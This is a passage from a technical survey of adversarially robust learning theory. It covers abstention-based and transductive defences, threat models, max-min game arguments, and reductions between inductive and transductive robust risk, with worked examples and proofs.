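A learner that sees the attacked test inputs before predicting can still fail completely if it must label all of them. Suppose that every training input is the same point a, and that two functions in the class agree at a but disagree at another point b. The adversary replaces every test input with b. The training data and test inputs are the same whichever function is the true one, so the learner's label for b is wrong under one of the two, and in that case it errs on the entire test set. The learner can avoid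 these errors only by abstaining.

A learner that always abstains makes no errors but is useless, so Goldwasser and colleagues measure two rates. They use equally large training and test sets, so m = n, and the game runs as follows:

1. The learner fits a predictor h to n labelled training examples.
2. Random draws supply n clean test inputs x̃_1, ..., x̃_n from the same distribution.
3. The adversary, who knows all of this as well as f and the learning rule, replaces as many of them as it likes, giving z̃_1, ..., z̃_n.
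4. The learner sees the altered inputs and chooses a set S of points that it accepts. It labels accepted points with h and abstains on the rest.

The two rates are

error rate = (1/n) · (number of i with z̃_i ∈ S and h(z̃_i) ≠ f(z̃_i)),

rejection rate = (1/n) · (number of i with x̃_i ∉ S).

The error rate is measured on the inputs the adversary submitted, and the rejection rate on the clean inputs they replaced. In general, there is no useful bound on how many submitted inputs the learner rejects, since it should reject all of them in the example with a and b. But the share it rejects is at most the rejection rate plus the share of inputs the adversary altered. If the rejection rate is 2% and the adversary alters 30% of the inputs, the learner rejects at most 32% of the submitted inputs.

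Learning an interval on a line shows how unlabelled test inputs can help. Suppose that all training examples are negative. The true positive interval, if there is one, must then lie in a gap between two neighbouring training points or beyond the outermost ones. The learner rejects all test inputs in any gap that contains more than k of them and labels the rest negative. If it accepts the gap that contains the true interval, that gap holds at most k test inputs, so the learner makes at most k errors. An adversary that puts more than k inputs into one gap only causes the learner to reject them.

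The general algorithm, Rejectron, applies the same idea to any class of finite VC dimension. It first chooses a hypothesis h with no training errors. Then, among all hypotheses that agree with h on every training input, it finds the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet rejected. If those inputs make up more than a fraction ε of the test set, it rejects every point on which the two hypotheses differ and searches again; otherwise it stops.

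When Rejectron stops, its error rate is at most ε, because f itself is among the hypotheses it searched. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the test set, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Rejectron never rejects a training input, since all the hypotheses it uses agree there. Clean test inputs come from the same distribution, and the accepted set depends on at most 1/ε + 1 hypotheses from a class of VC dimension d, so with high probability it rejects few of them. A smaller ε means fewer errors but allows more rejections. Balancing the two, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ both rates are at most

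√((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

for every altered test set the adversary could submit. For intervals (d = 2), 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this is about 7.6%.

Ordinary learning has a much better rate, of order d/n up to logarithmic factors. The square root is unavoidable here because, for every d, there is a class on which an adversary can force the two rates to add up to at least a constant times √(d/min(n, m)) on average, whatever the learner does. The worse rate results from allowing arbitrary inputs, and the lower bound does not show how well a transductive learner can do against small perturbations when it has to label every input.

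### The threat model of June 2021

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows and may do. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, proposed one that covers both of these defences, and used it to break runtime masking and cleansing. The steps are:

1. Random draws from D supply a clean labelled training set and a clean labelled test set.
2. The defender trains a model F on the training set.
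3. The attacker receives F, the training set, the test set with its labels, and the defender's updating procedure Γ. It perturbs each test input within the allowed limits and leaves the labels unchanged.
4. The defender receives the perturbed inputs without labels. It runs Γ on F, the training set and these inputs to produce an updated model F*.
5. A referee measures the loss of F* on the perturbed inputs, using the original labels. Its performance on any other input does not count.

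The attacker does not know the random choices Γ makes while it runs, which Chen and colleagues call its private randomness. If Γ makes no random choices and the loss is the share of wrong labels, the average score is the transductive risk TR that Montasser and colleagues defined four months later, with training and updating together as a single learning rule A.

To fit the abstention guarantee into this model, Chen and colleagues allow arbitrary perturbations, let Γ choose the accepted set S, and score the error and rejection rates as a pair.

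If Γ does make random choices, the definition of the risk must specify whether the attacker knows them. Write r for these choices and err(**z̃**, r) for the share of test inputs that the defender mislabels when the attacker submits **z̃**. For given training and test sets, the risk is

sup_{**z̃**} E_r err(**z̃**, r) if the attacker does not know r, and

E_r sup_{**z̃**} err(**z̃**, r) if it does.

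In the first expression, the expectation is inside the supremum, so the attacker must choose one batch that does well on average over r. In the second, the attacker can choose a different batch for each r, so the risk is at least as large.

For example, suppose the attacker can reach two points, and the defender tosses a fair coin to choose between two models, one that errs only at the first point and one that errs only at the second. The risk is 1/2 if the attacker does not know the result of the toss and 1 if it does.

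Chen and colleagues give randomized smoothing as a practical example. This defence adds random noise to copies of an input and returns the most common prediction. With few copies, an attacker who knew the noise could easily fool the defence. In Montasser and colleagues' definition, A is a deterministic function, so the learner has no randomness to hide.

### The value of moving second

A game with two models and two attacks shows what a defender can gain by moving after the attacker. The entries are the defender's losses.

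| | Attack a | Attack b |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Model 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If the defender moves first, it can lose up to 0.4 with model 1 and up to 0.3 with model 2, so it chooses model 2 and loses 0.3. This is the "min max", the smallest of the row maxima. If the attacker moves first, the defender answers attack a with model 1 and loses 0.1, or answers attack b with model 2 and loses 0.2, so the attacker chooses b. The defender's loss is then 0.2, the "max min" or largest of the column minima, which is 0.1 less than when the defender moves first.

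Moving second can never hurt. Let L(h, z) be the loss of model h under attack z. For any particular model h′ and attack z′,

min_h L(h, z′) ≤ L(h′, z′) ≤ max_z L(h′, z).

The left side does not depend on h′, and the right side does not depend on z′. The inequality therefore still holds when z′ is the attack that makes the left side largest and h′ is the model that makes the right side smallest, which gives

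max_z min_h L(h, z) ≤ min_h max_z L(h, z).

Private randomness can close the gap. If the defender uses model 1 with probability 1/4 and model 2 with probability 3/4, its expected loss is 0.25 under either attack. If the attacker tosses a fair coin between a and b, the defender's expected loss is 0.25 with either model. Neither side can then do better by changing its strategy alone, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The order of moves no longer matters as long as each side hides its random draw. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) prove in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that such an equilibrium exists whenever the defender draws its classifier from a finite list. Their risk also has the average over the defender's draw inside the supremum.

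Chen and colleagues applied the max-min inequality to robust classification. Let L(h; **z̃**, **ỹ**) be the share of perturbed test inputs that h mislabels. For each test set, the best model chosen after the attack does at least as well as the best one chosen before it. Averaging over test sets, and then requiring a single model for all of them, can only increase the right side, so

E max_{**z̃** ∈ U(**x̃**)} min_{h ∈ H} L(h; **z̃**, **ỹ**) ≤ min_{h ∈ H} E max_{**z̃** ∈ U(**x̃**)} L(h; **z̃**, **ỹ**).

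The right side is OPT_U, the smallest robust risk in the class. The left side resembles its transductive counterpart, but its inner minimum chooses h using the true test labels **ỹ**, which a transductive learner has to predict. The left side is therefore of little use for judging how well such a learner can do.

Chen and colleagues note that the left side is 0 when H has infinite VC dimension, since some model in the class then fits the perturbed test set perfectly. But infinite VC dimension only guarantees that the class can fit arbitrary labels on some large sets of points. The class must be able to fit arbitrary labels on every finite set, and the attacker must be unable to move two inputs with different labels to the same point.

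The left side can be 0 even when no learner can beat random guessing. Suppose H contains every predictor, the labels are fair coin tosses unrelated to the inputs, and the adversary does nothing. As long as no two test inputs coincide, some predictor in H labels all of them correctly, so the left side is 0. But no learner has a way to identify that predictor, so every learner errs on half of the test inputs on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the value of the game gives no insight into whether good transductive algorithms exist, and they prove a separate theorem about Gaussian data to show that some do.

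### When the distribution is known

Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, study the same question without a training sample, since both players know the data distribution. The defender may predict positive on any measurable region A, without restriction to a hypothesis class.

Let p₀ and p₁ be the distributions of negative and positive inputs, and let π be the probability of a negative label. The adversary replaces them with distributions p₀′ and p₁′ that it can reach by moving no part of the probability farther than γ. The defender's loss is

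π p₀′(A) + (1 − π) p₁′(Aᶜ),

where Aᶜ is the region in which it predicts negative. If the defender moves first, its best result is the smallest robust risk of any classifier. If the adversary moves first, the defender can fit A to the attacked distributions.

Pydi and Jog prove that the two values are equal in ordinary finite-dimensional space under any norm, for every p₀, p₁, π and γ. Both players also have optimal strategies that use no randomness, so the game has a pure Nash equilibrium.

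Pydi and Jog extend the equality to complete, separable metric spaces with the midpoint property, meaning that for any two points, some third point lies exactly halfway between them. A space where all distinct points are at distance 1 lacks this property. In these more general spaces, the theorem guarantees an optimal pair of attacked distributions only if the two labels are equally common, and it never guarantees an optimal region A. Strategies arbitrarily close to an equilibrium always exist. All these results assume two labels, the 0-1 loss and perturbation sets that are balls. Pydi and Jog leave other perturbation sets open.

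The equality holds in the earlier threshold example, where γ = 0.1 and no fixed predictor has a robust risk below 0.2. If the adversary moves first, it can shift the negative inputs between 0.3 and 0.5 up by 0.1 and the positive inputs between 0.5 and 0.7 down by 0.1. Both groups then land between 0.4 and 0.6, where every point is equally likely to have either label. Even a defender that knows how the adversary shifts each group errs on half of these inputs, which make up 0.4 of the total, so its risk is also 0.2.

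The same attack works on a finite test set, so no transductive learner can have a TR below 0.2 in this example, however much training data it has. More generally, when Pydi and Jog's conditions hold, a defender that knows D and can use any classifier gains nothing by waiting for the attack. A transductive learner can therefore outperform the best inductive one only if data is limited or the inductive learner cannot use every classifier.

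## When the two risks are equal and when they differ, June to October 2021

When data is limited, one way to compare the two settings is to convert a learner for one into a learner for the other and see how its risk changes. This conversion is called a reduction. If reductions that preserve the risk exist in both directions, neither setting is easier than the other.

Montasser and colleagues compared inductive and transductive robust risk in October 2021. Without an adversary, standard reductions between the two settings work in both directions. With an adversary, an inductive learner still works as a transductive one, but the standard reverse reduction preserves the risk only if the test set has a single point. This contradicts a proof Chen and colleagues had published four months earlier that transductive learning is strictly easier in the single-point case.

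### Reductions without an adversary

When U(x) contains only x, the test inputs are unperturbed. An inductive learner can then be used as a transductive one by fitting a predictor h to the training data and applying it to each test input. The test examples are fresh draws from D, so the expected fraction of errors is the ordinary risk of h, and TR = IR.

The other direction takes more work, because a predictor has to label whatever single input x arrives, while a transductive learner expects a batch of m. If m = 1, the predictor can run the transductive learner on a batch that consists of x alone. If m is larger, it can fill the batch with training inputs:

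1. It splits its labelled sample into n training examples and m − 1 stand-ins, and discards the labels of the stand-ins.
2. When x arrives, it inserts x among the stand-ins at a random position.
3. It runs the transductive learner on the n training examples and this batch, and outputs the label for x.

Because x and the stand-ins are independent draws from D, the batch has the same distribution as a real test set, and x is equally likely to be any of its members. The probability of an error on x is therefore the average error over the batch:

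IR_{n+m−1} = TR_{n,m}.

Montasser and colleagues train on half of a sample of size n and use the other half, minus one point, as stand-ins for test points. This gives IR_n = TR_{n/2,n/2}. Halving the training data at most doubles an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

For example, take the crude learner from the first section, which cuts a batch of three at its widest gap. If the two stand-ins are a and b, with a below b, the resulting predictor is a threshold halfway between them. An input below a is the lowest of the three and gets a negative label, and an input above b gets a positive one. An input between them gets a positive label if it is closer to b.

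In the threshold example, inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and labels turn positive at 0.5. The ordinary risk of this predictor is the distance between the midpoint and 0.5, which averages 1/6. Counting errors in random batches of three gives the same result. The lowest point gets a wrong label with probability 1/8, the middle one with probability 1/4 and the highest with probability 1/8. These add up to an average of half an error per batch, or 1/6 per point.

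### An inductive learner facing a perturbed batch

Now let the adversary perturb the test inputs. An inductive learner can still label them one by one, and its risk still does not change. The reason is that for any fixed predictor h, the supremum of the average error equals the average of the suprema:

sup_{**z̃** ∈ U(**x̃**)} (1/m) Σᵢ 1{h(z̃_i) ≠ ỹ_i} = (1/m) Σᵢ sup_{z ∈ U(x̃_i)} 1{h(z) ≠ ỹ_i}.

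The left side cannot exceed the right, because in any batch each term is at most its own supremum. The adversary can attain the right side by choosing, for each i, a point of U(x̃_i) that h mislabels, or any point of U(x̃_i) if h mislabels none. It may submit these points together because the condition **z̃** ∈ U(**x̃**) restricts each input separately. The resulting batch has an error at every i where one is possible.

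Each term on the right has expectation R_U(h; D), because each test example is a fresh draw from D. Averaging over training samples too gives TR = IR for every m. Montasser and colleagues state only that TR is at most IR, which is enough to show that the transductive setting is no harder. Chen and colleagues had made the same observation in June.

The equality needs both assumptions. If h could change with the batch, altering one input might change the label h gives another, and the best attacks on the separate points might not work together. If the adversary could alter only one input in the batch, it could not carry out all the separate attacks at once. For example, suppose h labels ten clean test points correctly, but the adversary could make it mislabel any of them. With one alteration allowed, the worst average error is 0.1, while the average of the ten separate suprema is 1.

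### A test set of one point

With a single test input, the transductive risk is

TR_{n,1}(A; D) = E sup_{z ∈ U(x̃)} 1{A(**x**, **y**, z) ≠ ỹ}.

For a given training sample, the label A(**x**, **y**, z) depends only on z. Define a predictor by h(z) = A(**x**, **y**, z). It is a fixed function from inputs to labels, determined before the attack even if nobody has computed its values yet. Putting h into the formula for the inductive risk gives the same expression, so

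IR_n = TR_{n,1}.

This holds for every distribution and every perturbation set, and it requires no additional training data. It also holds separately for each training sample and test example, so it does not rely on averaging.

A learner that adapts to its test input can still give the same answers as a fixed predictor. Suppose the largest negative training input is 0.4 and the smallest positive one is 0.6. Any threshold between them fits the training data. When the test input z arrives, the learner picks the fitting threshold farthest from z, so that a small perturbation is unlikely to have carried z across it. For z = 0.48 it picks 0.6 and answers "negative". For z = 0.55 it picks 0.4 and answers "positive". Over all possible inputs, its answers are those of a fixed threshold at 0.5. An adversary that knows the learning rule and the training data can work out this threshold in advance and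 attack it directly.

Moving second therefore gives a learner no advantage when there is only one test input. It can help only if the learner's label for one input depends on other inputs that the adversary has also perturbed.

A transductive learner with m test points can treat each point as a separate test set of one. The best achievable TR_{n,m} is therefore at most the best achievable TR_{n,1}, which equals the best achievable IR_n, so the transductive and inductive risks can differ only when m is at least 2. The equality also means that one can design an inductive learner by designing a transductive learner that needs only one test point. Montasser later reported that work on such one-point learners had led to an inductive learner with optimal worst-case risk.

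If the learner makes private random choices, the comparison must treat them the same way in both settings. A transductive learner that tosses a coin after the attack corresponds to a predictor that tosses a coin each time it labels an input, not to one that tosses the coin during training and reveals the result to the adversary.

### Why properness matters less in the transductive setting

The predictor h can be improper even if the transductive learner always uses members of the hypothesis class. In the class behind the 2019 impossibility theorem, for example, no two hypotheses share a negative point, so for any test input z the learner can find a hypothesis that labels z positive. But it uses different hypotheses for different inputs, and the combined predictor labels every input positive, which no hypothesis in the class does.

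Montasser and colleagues show that requiring a transductive learner to be proper never increases its error by much, because any such learner can replace its m labels with the closest list of labels that some hypothesis in the class produces on the perturbed inputs.

Suppose that some hypothesis has zero robust risk and that the original list is wrong on a share ε of the points. The class can then produce the correct list, so the list it can produce that is closest to the original differs from the original on at most a share ε. That closest list therefore differs from the correct list on at most 2ε.

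In the agnostic setting, suppose the original learner has risk OPT_U + ε. On average, its labels and the best hypothesis's labels are together wrong on at most a 2·OPT_U + ε fraction of the points, so the two lists of labels differ on at most that fraction. The list from the class closest to the original learner's is no farther from it than the best hypothesis's list, so the proper learner has risk at most 3·OPT_U + 2ε.

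The 2019 theorem has no transductive counterpart because a proper inductive learner must find one hypothesis that withstands every possible attack, while a proper transductive learner needs only one that labels the given batch well. This difference also arises without an adversary. Montasser and colleagues point out that the stand-in reduction can also turn a proper transductive learner into an improper inductive one when all the inputs are clean.

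### Why the stand-in reduction fails

When m is greater than 1, the predictor needs m − 1 stand-ins that resemble the other inputs in an attacked batch. Its training inputs are clean, but the adversary in the transductive game may have perturbed every input in the batch. The predictor has no access to the perturbations the adversary would have applied to the stand-ins, so it cannot reproduce such a batch.

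Montasser and colleagues consider using the clean inputs anyway. This requires that x always belongs to U(x), since otherwise a clean stand-in might be a point that the adversary could never submit. The resulting predictor has the inductive risk

E (1/m) Σᵢ sup_{z ∈ U(x̃_i)} 1{A(**x**, **y**, **x̃** with z in place of x̃_i)(z) ≠ ỹ_i}.

This formula, called the reduction risk here, differs from TR in two ways. The supremum is inside the sum, so the adversary chooses its attack after learning which point counts. The adversary also perturbs only that point and leaves the others clean.

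Montasser and colleagues describe the reduction risk as "only a (loose) upper bound" on TR. They explain this using only the first difference. The adversary in the transductive game has to commit to one batch that causes errors on many points at once, whereas the adversary in the reduction can prepare a separate attack for each point. This favours the adversary in the reduction, but the second difference favours the learner and can be large enough to put the reduction risk below TR.

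Two artificial learning rules show both effects. All true labels are positive, clean inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the adversary may either leave an input unchanged or add 10 to it. Anyone who sees a batch can therefore tell which inputs the adversary has altered. Both rules label everything positive, with one exception each:

- Rule A labels an altered point negative if it is the only altered point in the batch.
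- Rule B labels all altered points negative if the batch contains at least two of them.

Let m be at least 2. In the transductive game, if the adversary alters exactly one input, Rule A mislabels that input. If the adversary alters more than one, Rule A labels every input correctly. The adversary can therefore cause only one error, so TR = 1/m. In the reduction, the stand-ins are clean, so an altered test input is always the only altered input. Rule A always mislabels it, so the reduction risk is 1.

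Against Rule B, the adversary alters the whole batch and causes an error on every point, so TR = 1. In the reduction, it can alter only the point whose error counts, and the other points are clean stand-ins. The batch therefore never contains two altered points, and the reduction risk is 0.

The phrase "upper bound" becomes correct if the adversary may also perturb the stand-ins after learning which point counts. The risk is then

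E (1/m) Σᵢ sup_{**z̃** ∈ U(**x̃**)} 1{A(**x**, **y**, **z̃**)(z̃_i) ≠ ỹ_i}.

Here the adversary chooses a whole batch for each i. Moving a supremum inside an average never decreases the result, so this risk is at least TR. But the adversary now alters part of the learner's training data, so this is no longer an ordinary inductive risk.

| Rule | TR | Clean stand-ins | Stand-ins perturbed by the adversary |
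|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/m | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The risk with perturbed stand-ins is also at most m times TR. If any batch causes an error on some point, its average error is at least 1/m, while that draw contributes at most 1 to this risk. The adversary can leave the stand-ins clean, so the reduction risk is no larger and is also at most m·TR. Rule A attains this factor.

The bound is useless for large test sets. If a transductive learner's error on n test points is of order d/n, the inductive bound is of order d, but risk is at most 1.

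The predictor could instead perturb the stand-ins itself. This works for Rule A, since an altered test input is then never the only altered one, but it does not work for every rule. For m = 2, let Rule C mislabel the first point if both points or neither are altered, and the second point if exactly one is. Every batch then has exactly one wrong label, so TR = 1/2. In the reduction, the adversary knows whether the predictor has altered its one stand-in, and can always cause an error by choosing whether to alter the test input. The risk is therefore 1, whichever the predictor chooses in advance. If the predictor decided by a private coin toss after the attack, the adversary could only guess, and the risk would be 1/2.

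Choosing a batch jointly therefore restrains the adversary, because an alteration that causes an error on one point may prevent an error on another. It also helps the adversary, because altering one input can change the label of another, as in the first section's batch of three.

The failure of this reduction does not prove that the best transductive learner is better than the best inductive one. Rules A, B and C are all worse than the constant answer "positive", which has no errors in either setting. Montasser and colleagues therefore conclude only that transductive robust learning might be inherently easier. Proving a gap would require showing that every inductive learner does worse than some transductive one.

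### A published gap for a single Gaussian test point

Chen and colleagues published a theorem of this kind in June 2021. It uses Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, with an unknown vector θ of length √p, noise of standard deviation σ and shifts of up to γ in each of the p coordinates. The test set contains one example.

For a target error ε below 1/3, Chen and colleagues set σ² to a constant times √(p log(1/ε)). The number n of training examples must be at least of order log²(1/ε) and at most of order γ²√(p log(1/ε))/log p. They take p large enough for this range to contain some values of n. The theorem has two parts:

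- every inductive learner has an expected robust error of at least (1 − ε)/2;
- some transductive learner has an expected robust error of at most ε, and runs in polynomial time.

With ε = 0.01, every inductive learner would be wrong at least 49.5% of the time, almost as often as a coin toss, while the transductive one would be wrong at most 1% of the time. The first part follows from Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound. The second rests on an explicit algorithm:

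1. It splits the training data in a fixed way into a fitting set and a checking set.
2. It multiplies each input in the fitting set by its label, averages the results and rescales the average to length 1. This gives a vector w, which predicts the sign of its inner product with an input.
3. When the perturbed test input z arrives, it adds a multiple of z to w to obtain a classifier w₊ that labels z positive by a wide margin. It subtracts a multiple of z to obtain a classifier w₋ that labels z negative by an equally wide margin, and rescales both to length 1.
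4. It counts how many examples in the checking set have a small margin under each classifier. The margin of an example is its label times the classifier's inner product with its input, so a wrong prediction has a negative margin.
5. It gives z the label of the classifier with fewer small margins.

z contains information about θ. If the true label is positive, z is θ plus noise and a small perturbation, so adding it to w brings w closer to θ and subtracting it moves w away. The classifier with the right label should therefore do slightly better on other examples. Chen and colleagues need only enough data to tell which of the two classifiers is better, which takes far fewer examples than estimating θ accurately. Neither classifier has to be robust on the whole distribution.

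### The conflict with the one-point identity

The two parts cannot both hold against the same white-box adversary. The algorithm uses a fixed split and makes no random choices, so for a given training sample its answer depends only on z. These answers therefore form a fixed predictor, whose inductive risk equals the algorithm's transductive risk by the identity for m = 1. The second part implies that this risk is at most ε, but the first implies that it is at least (1 − ε)/2, which is greater than ε whenever ε is below 1/3.

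The error is in the last step of the proof of the second part. The earlier steps compare how often each classifier would have a small margin on fresh examples from D, and show that the classifier with the right label has the lower rate, by an amount of order 1/√log(1/ε). These steps bound the effect of the perturbation by its size alone, so they are valid for any attack.

The proof then has to show that the same difference appears on the checking set. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, under which an average over independent examples is unlikely to be far from its expectation. The inequality applies when the classifier is chosen independently of those examples. But w₊ and w₋ both depend on z, and in Chen and colleagues' threat model the attacker receives the whole training set before choosing z. The attacker can therefore fit z to the checking set, which breaks the independence that the inequality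 requires.

A rough calculation shows how such an attack works. Let the checking set have n₁ examples, and let **a** be the average of label times input over these examples. Each coordinate of **a** is the corresponding coordinate of θ plus noise of standard deviation σ/√n₁. Before the attack, the test input times its label has an inner product of about p with **a**.

The attacker shifts every coordinate of the input by γ in the direction that lowers this inner product. This reduces the inner product by γ times the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of **a**, a reduction of at least about 0.8·γpσ/√n₁. In the proof, n is at most γ²σ²/(16 log p) and the checking set is at most half of the training data, so the reduction is at least about 4.5·p√(log p), several times the original inner product.

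After the attack, the test input points away from the average of the checking set. The two classifiers differ only by a multiple of z, so the one with the wrong label has the larger average margin on the checking set and usually also has fewer small margins. The condition on n that makes the first part of the theorem true also makes the checking set small enough for the attacker to exploit.

The algorithm works against an attacker who knows nothing about the checking set, because Hoeffding's inequality then applies. But the fixed predictor that gives the same answers works equally well against that attacker. The apparent gap comes from giving the attacker less information in the second part than in the first, not from the order in which the two sides move.

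### The Gaussian model with more test points

Schmidt and colleagues' attack also rules out the second part directly. When n is below the stated limit, subtracting the best estimate μ of θ from positive inputs and adding it to negative ones makes the two labels indistinguishable, given the training sample. A transductive learner that receives one such input has no information about the input's label, so it is wrong half the time. Splitting the training data at random and in secret would not help, because the attack does not depend on what the learner does.

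The same attack works on a test set of any size. After the attack, each positive input equals θ − μ plus noise, and each negative input equals −(θ − μ) plus noise. With enough test points, a learner might be able to sort them into two groups, but it could not tell which group is positive. This is because θ has a Gaussian distribution in Schmidt and colleagues' proof, and θ − μ and its negative are equally likely given the training sample. Any labelling of the batch therefore has an even chance of being right on any given point.

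The attack is possible whenever no coordinate of μ exceeds γ, which in their proof has probability at least 1 − 1/p. So their lower bound of (1 − 1/p)/2, averaged over θ, holds for both IR and TR with every m. In this range of n, the Gaussian model shows no gap between the two settings.

Five of the seven people who wrote the June paper returned to the subject in October 2021 with *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021). The new paper keeps the threat model, including the attacker's access to the training data, but its main text omits the separation theorem. Its evidence for transductive defences is experimental.

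## A transductive learner with error linear in the VC dimension, October 2021

The failure of the stand-in reduction left open whether transductive robust learning is easier than inductive robust learning. A transductive learner in the same October 2021 paper by Montasser and colleagues gave a reason to think it is easier. Its error grows only linearly with the VC dimension d, whereas the best inductive guarantee then known could grow exponentially. The learner works for nearly any perturbation set, labels every test input and always uses a hypothesis from the class. However, its guarantee compares it with the best hypothesis against a stronger adversary than the one it faces.

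### Reasoning back from a perturbed input

When the adversary replaces x with z, the learner sees only z. But the learner knows the perturbation sets, so it can work out which points z could have come from. These possible origins of z form the set

U⁻¹(z) = {x : z ∈ U(x)}.

If U(x) is the ball of radius γ around x, then U⁻¹(z) is the ball of radius γ around z. This set includes points that D never produces, because the learner does not know D.

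The learner receives n labelled training points z_1, ..., z_n, which the adversary may also have perturbed, and n perturbed test inputs z̃_1, ..., z̃_n. It searches the hypothesis class for an h that meets two conditions:

1. For every training point z_i, h gives the correct label y_i to all possible origins of z_i.
2. For every test input z̃_j, h gives all possible origins of z̃_j the same label as z̃_j itself.

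The learner then labels each test input z̃_j with h(z̃_j). For balls, the second condition only requires that the boundary between the two labels stay away from every test input. The condition never specifies a test input's label, because the learner does not know it.

For example, let γ = 0.1 and let the class consist of thresholds. Clean inputs lie either between 0 and 0.3, where labels are negative, or between 0.75 and 1, where they are positive. The training set has a negative point at 0.1 and a positive one at 0.8, so the first condition allows any threshold between 0.2 and 0.7. An inductive learner that fits these two points robustly might choose 0.25.

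Now the adversary submits the test inputs 0.28, 0.39 and 0.66. The threshold at 0.25 would mislabel the first two, but the second condition rules it out because 0.25 is less than 0.1 from 0.28. Only thresholds between 0.49 and 0.56 meet both conditions, and they label all three inputs correctly.

In this example, the learner looks for a gap wider than 0.2 in the combined training and test data. The adversary cannot close the true 0.45-wide gap because it can move each side inwards by only 0.1. It may open a second gap among the negative inputs by pushing some of them apart, but the learner can cut there only if no negative training point lies above the cut. If many clean test points lay above it, some training points probably would too.

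### From perturbed errors to clean errors

The proof of the general theorem formalizes this argument. The learner never sees the clean test point x̃_j, but x̃_j is one of the possible origins of z̃_j. By the second condition, h(x̃_j) = h(z̃_j), so h errs on the perturbed input exactly when it errs on the clean one. The clean training point x_i is also a possible origin of z_i, so h(x_i) = y_i by the first condition.

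The error count no longer involves the adversary's changes to the inputs. The remaining step is to bound how many errors h can make on n clean test points if it makes none on n clean training points. The adversary can still influence which h the learner chooses, and it acts after seeing both samples.

To deal with this, the proof draws all 2n clean examples first and then splits them at random into a training half and a test half. This gives the same distribution as drawing the two samples separately. Whatever h the learner ends up with, its labels on the 2n clean points form one of a limited number of lists. By Sauer's lemma, a standard result about VC dimension, a class of VC dimension d produces at most

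C(2n, 0) + C(2n, 1) + ... + C(2n, d)

different lists on 2n points, where C(2n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. For d of at least 2, this sum is at most (2n)ᵈ. For d = 1 it is 2n + 1, which makes no practical difference.

This collection of lists depends only on the 2n clean points, not on the split or the perturbations, so the adversary can only influence which of the lists the learner uses. It is therefore enough to show that, under a random split, any list in the collection is unlikely to have no errors on the training half but many on the test half.

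Take one list with s errors. The first error falls in the test half with probability 1/2. Given that it does, the second falls there with probability (n − 1)/(2n − 1), which is less than 1/2, and so on. All s errors therefore fall in the test half with probability at most 2⁻ˢ. Adding up this probability over all lists with more than εn errors gives a total of at most

(2n)ᵈ · 2^{−εn}.

Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ over the two clean samples, every h that meets the two conditions errs on at most a share

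ε = (d log(2n) + log(1/δ))/n

of the perturbed test inputs, with logarithms to base 2. This holds for all perturbations of the 2n inputs at once, so it covers a white-box adversary. The theorem assumes that some hypothesis has zero robust risk against the enlarged perturbation set defined below, which ensures that the search succeeds.

For d = 1, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is (10.97 + 4.32)/1,000, or about 1.5%. Counting directly gives the same answer. There are at most 2,001 lists, and each one with 16 or more errors has no errors on the training half with probability at most 1/65,536. The probability that this happens for any such list is therefore at most about 3%, which is below the allowed 5%. Lowering the threshold to 15 errors would raise this bound to about 6%. So with probability at least 95%, the learner makes at most 15 errors on 1,000 attacked inputs.

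The transductive risk TR is an average over samples, not a bound that holds with high probability. Adding up the failure probabilities at all error levels gives a TR of at most (d log(2n) + 1.5)/n, or about 1.2% in this example.

With d = 10, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 training examples, the bound is again about 1.5%. The 2019 inductive bound depends on d·d*, which can be about 20,000 for this d. When it is that large, the inductive bound gives no guarantee from 10,000 examples.

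The linear dependence on d is unavoidable. If U(x) contains only x, the problem becomes ordinary transductive learning. *Even Sharper Bounds for Transductive Learning and Its Applications* (2026) gives a minimax lower bound of order d/n for that problem when the test set is at least as large as the training set, so the 2021 bound is within a logarithmic factor of optimal.

### Why the test set must be large

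The theorem uses as many test inputs as training examples, and the argument fails for small test sets. With m test points, all s errors fall in the test part with probability at most (m/(n + m))ˢ. For m = 1, a list with one error passes with probability 1/(n + 1). There can be n + 1 such lists even when d = 1, one for each point, and their probabilities add up to 1, so the bound is useless.

A simple class shows that this is not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose there is no adversary, all labels are positive, and each hypothesis is negative at at most one point. If inputs are drawn from a continuous distribution, the test inputs almost surely differ from all training inputs. For any batch, the learner can choose a hypothesis that is negative at the first test input and positive everywhere else. This hypothesis meets both conditions and makes exactly one error.

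The theorem covers this choice because it holds for every hypothesis that meets the conditions. One error is a rate of 0.1% in a batch of 1,000 but 100% in a batch of one. A better rule for choosing among the eligible hypotheses would avoid the error here, but the theorem does not supply one. This is why the identity IR_n = TR_{n,1} could not turn the 2021 learner into an equally good inductive one.

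### Perturbed training data

In the definition of TR, the adversary changes only the test inputs. The theorem also allows it to change the training inputs, choosing each z_i from U(x_i) after seeing both samples. The proof needs no extra step for this because the first condition already covers every possible origin of each training point. Montasser and colleagues believed these were the first non-trivial guarantees of this kind.

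The adversary still cannot change training labels or add its own examples. If it could flip labels, the first condition might force the learner to reproduce the false labels or leave it with no eligible hypothesis.

When the training data are known to be clean, the first condition is stricter than the proof requires, because h only needs to label each training point itself correctly. The second condition protects the learner from attacks at test time. RERM instead requires robustness around the training points and does not use the test inputs.

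### A dimension that takes the perturbations into account

The proof counts every list of labels that the class can produce on the clean points, but the learner can use only those from hypotheses that are constant on the possible origins of each perturbed point. A class may have few such hypotheses even if its VC dimension is large, so Montasser and colleagues define a relaxed robust shattering dimension, which can replace d in the theorem.

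In the form the theorem uses, a set of clean points x_1, ..., x_k is shattered if, for every pattern of labels y_1, ..., y_k, there are perturbations z_i ∈ U(x_i) and a hypothesis h that gives the label y_i to every possible origin of z_i, for all i. The perturbations may depend on the labels. The dimension is the size of the largest shattered set.

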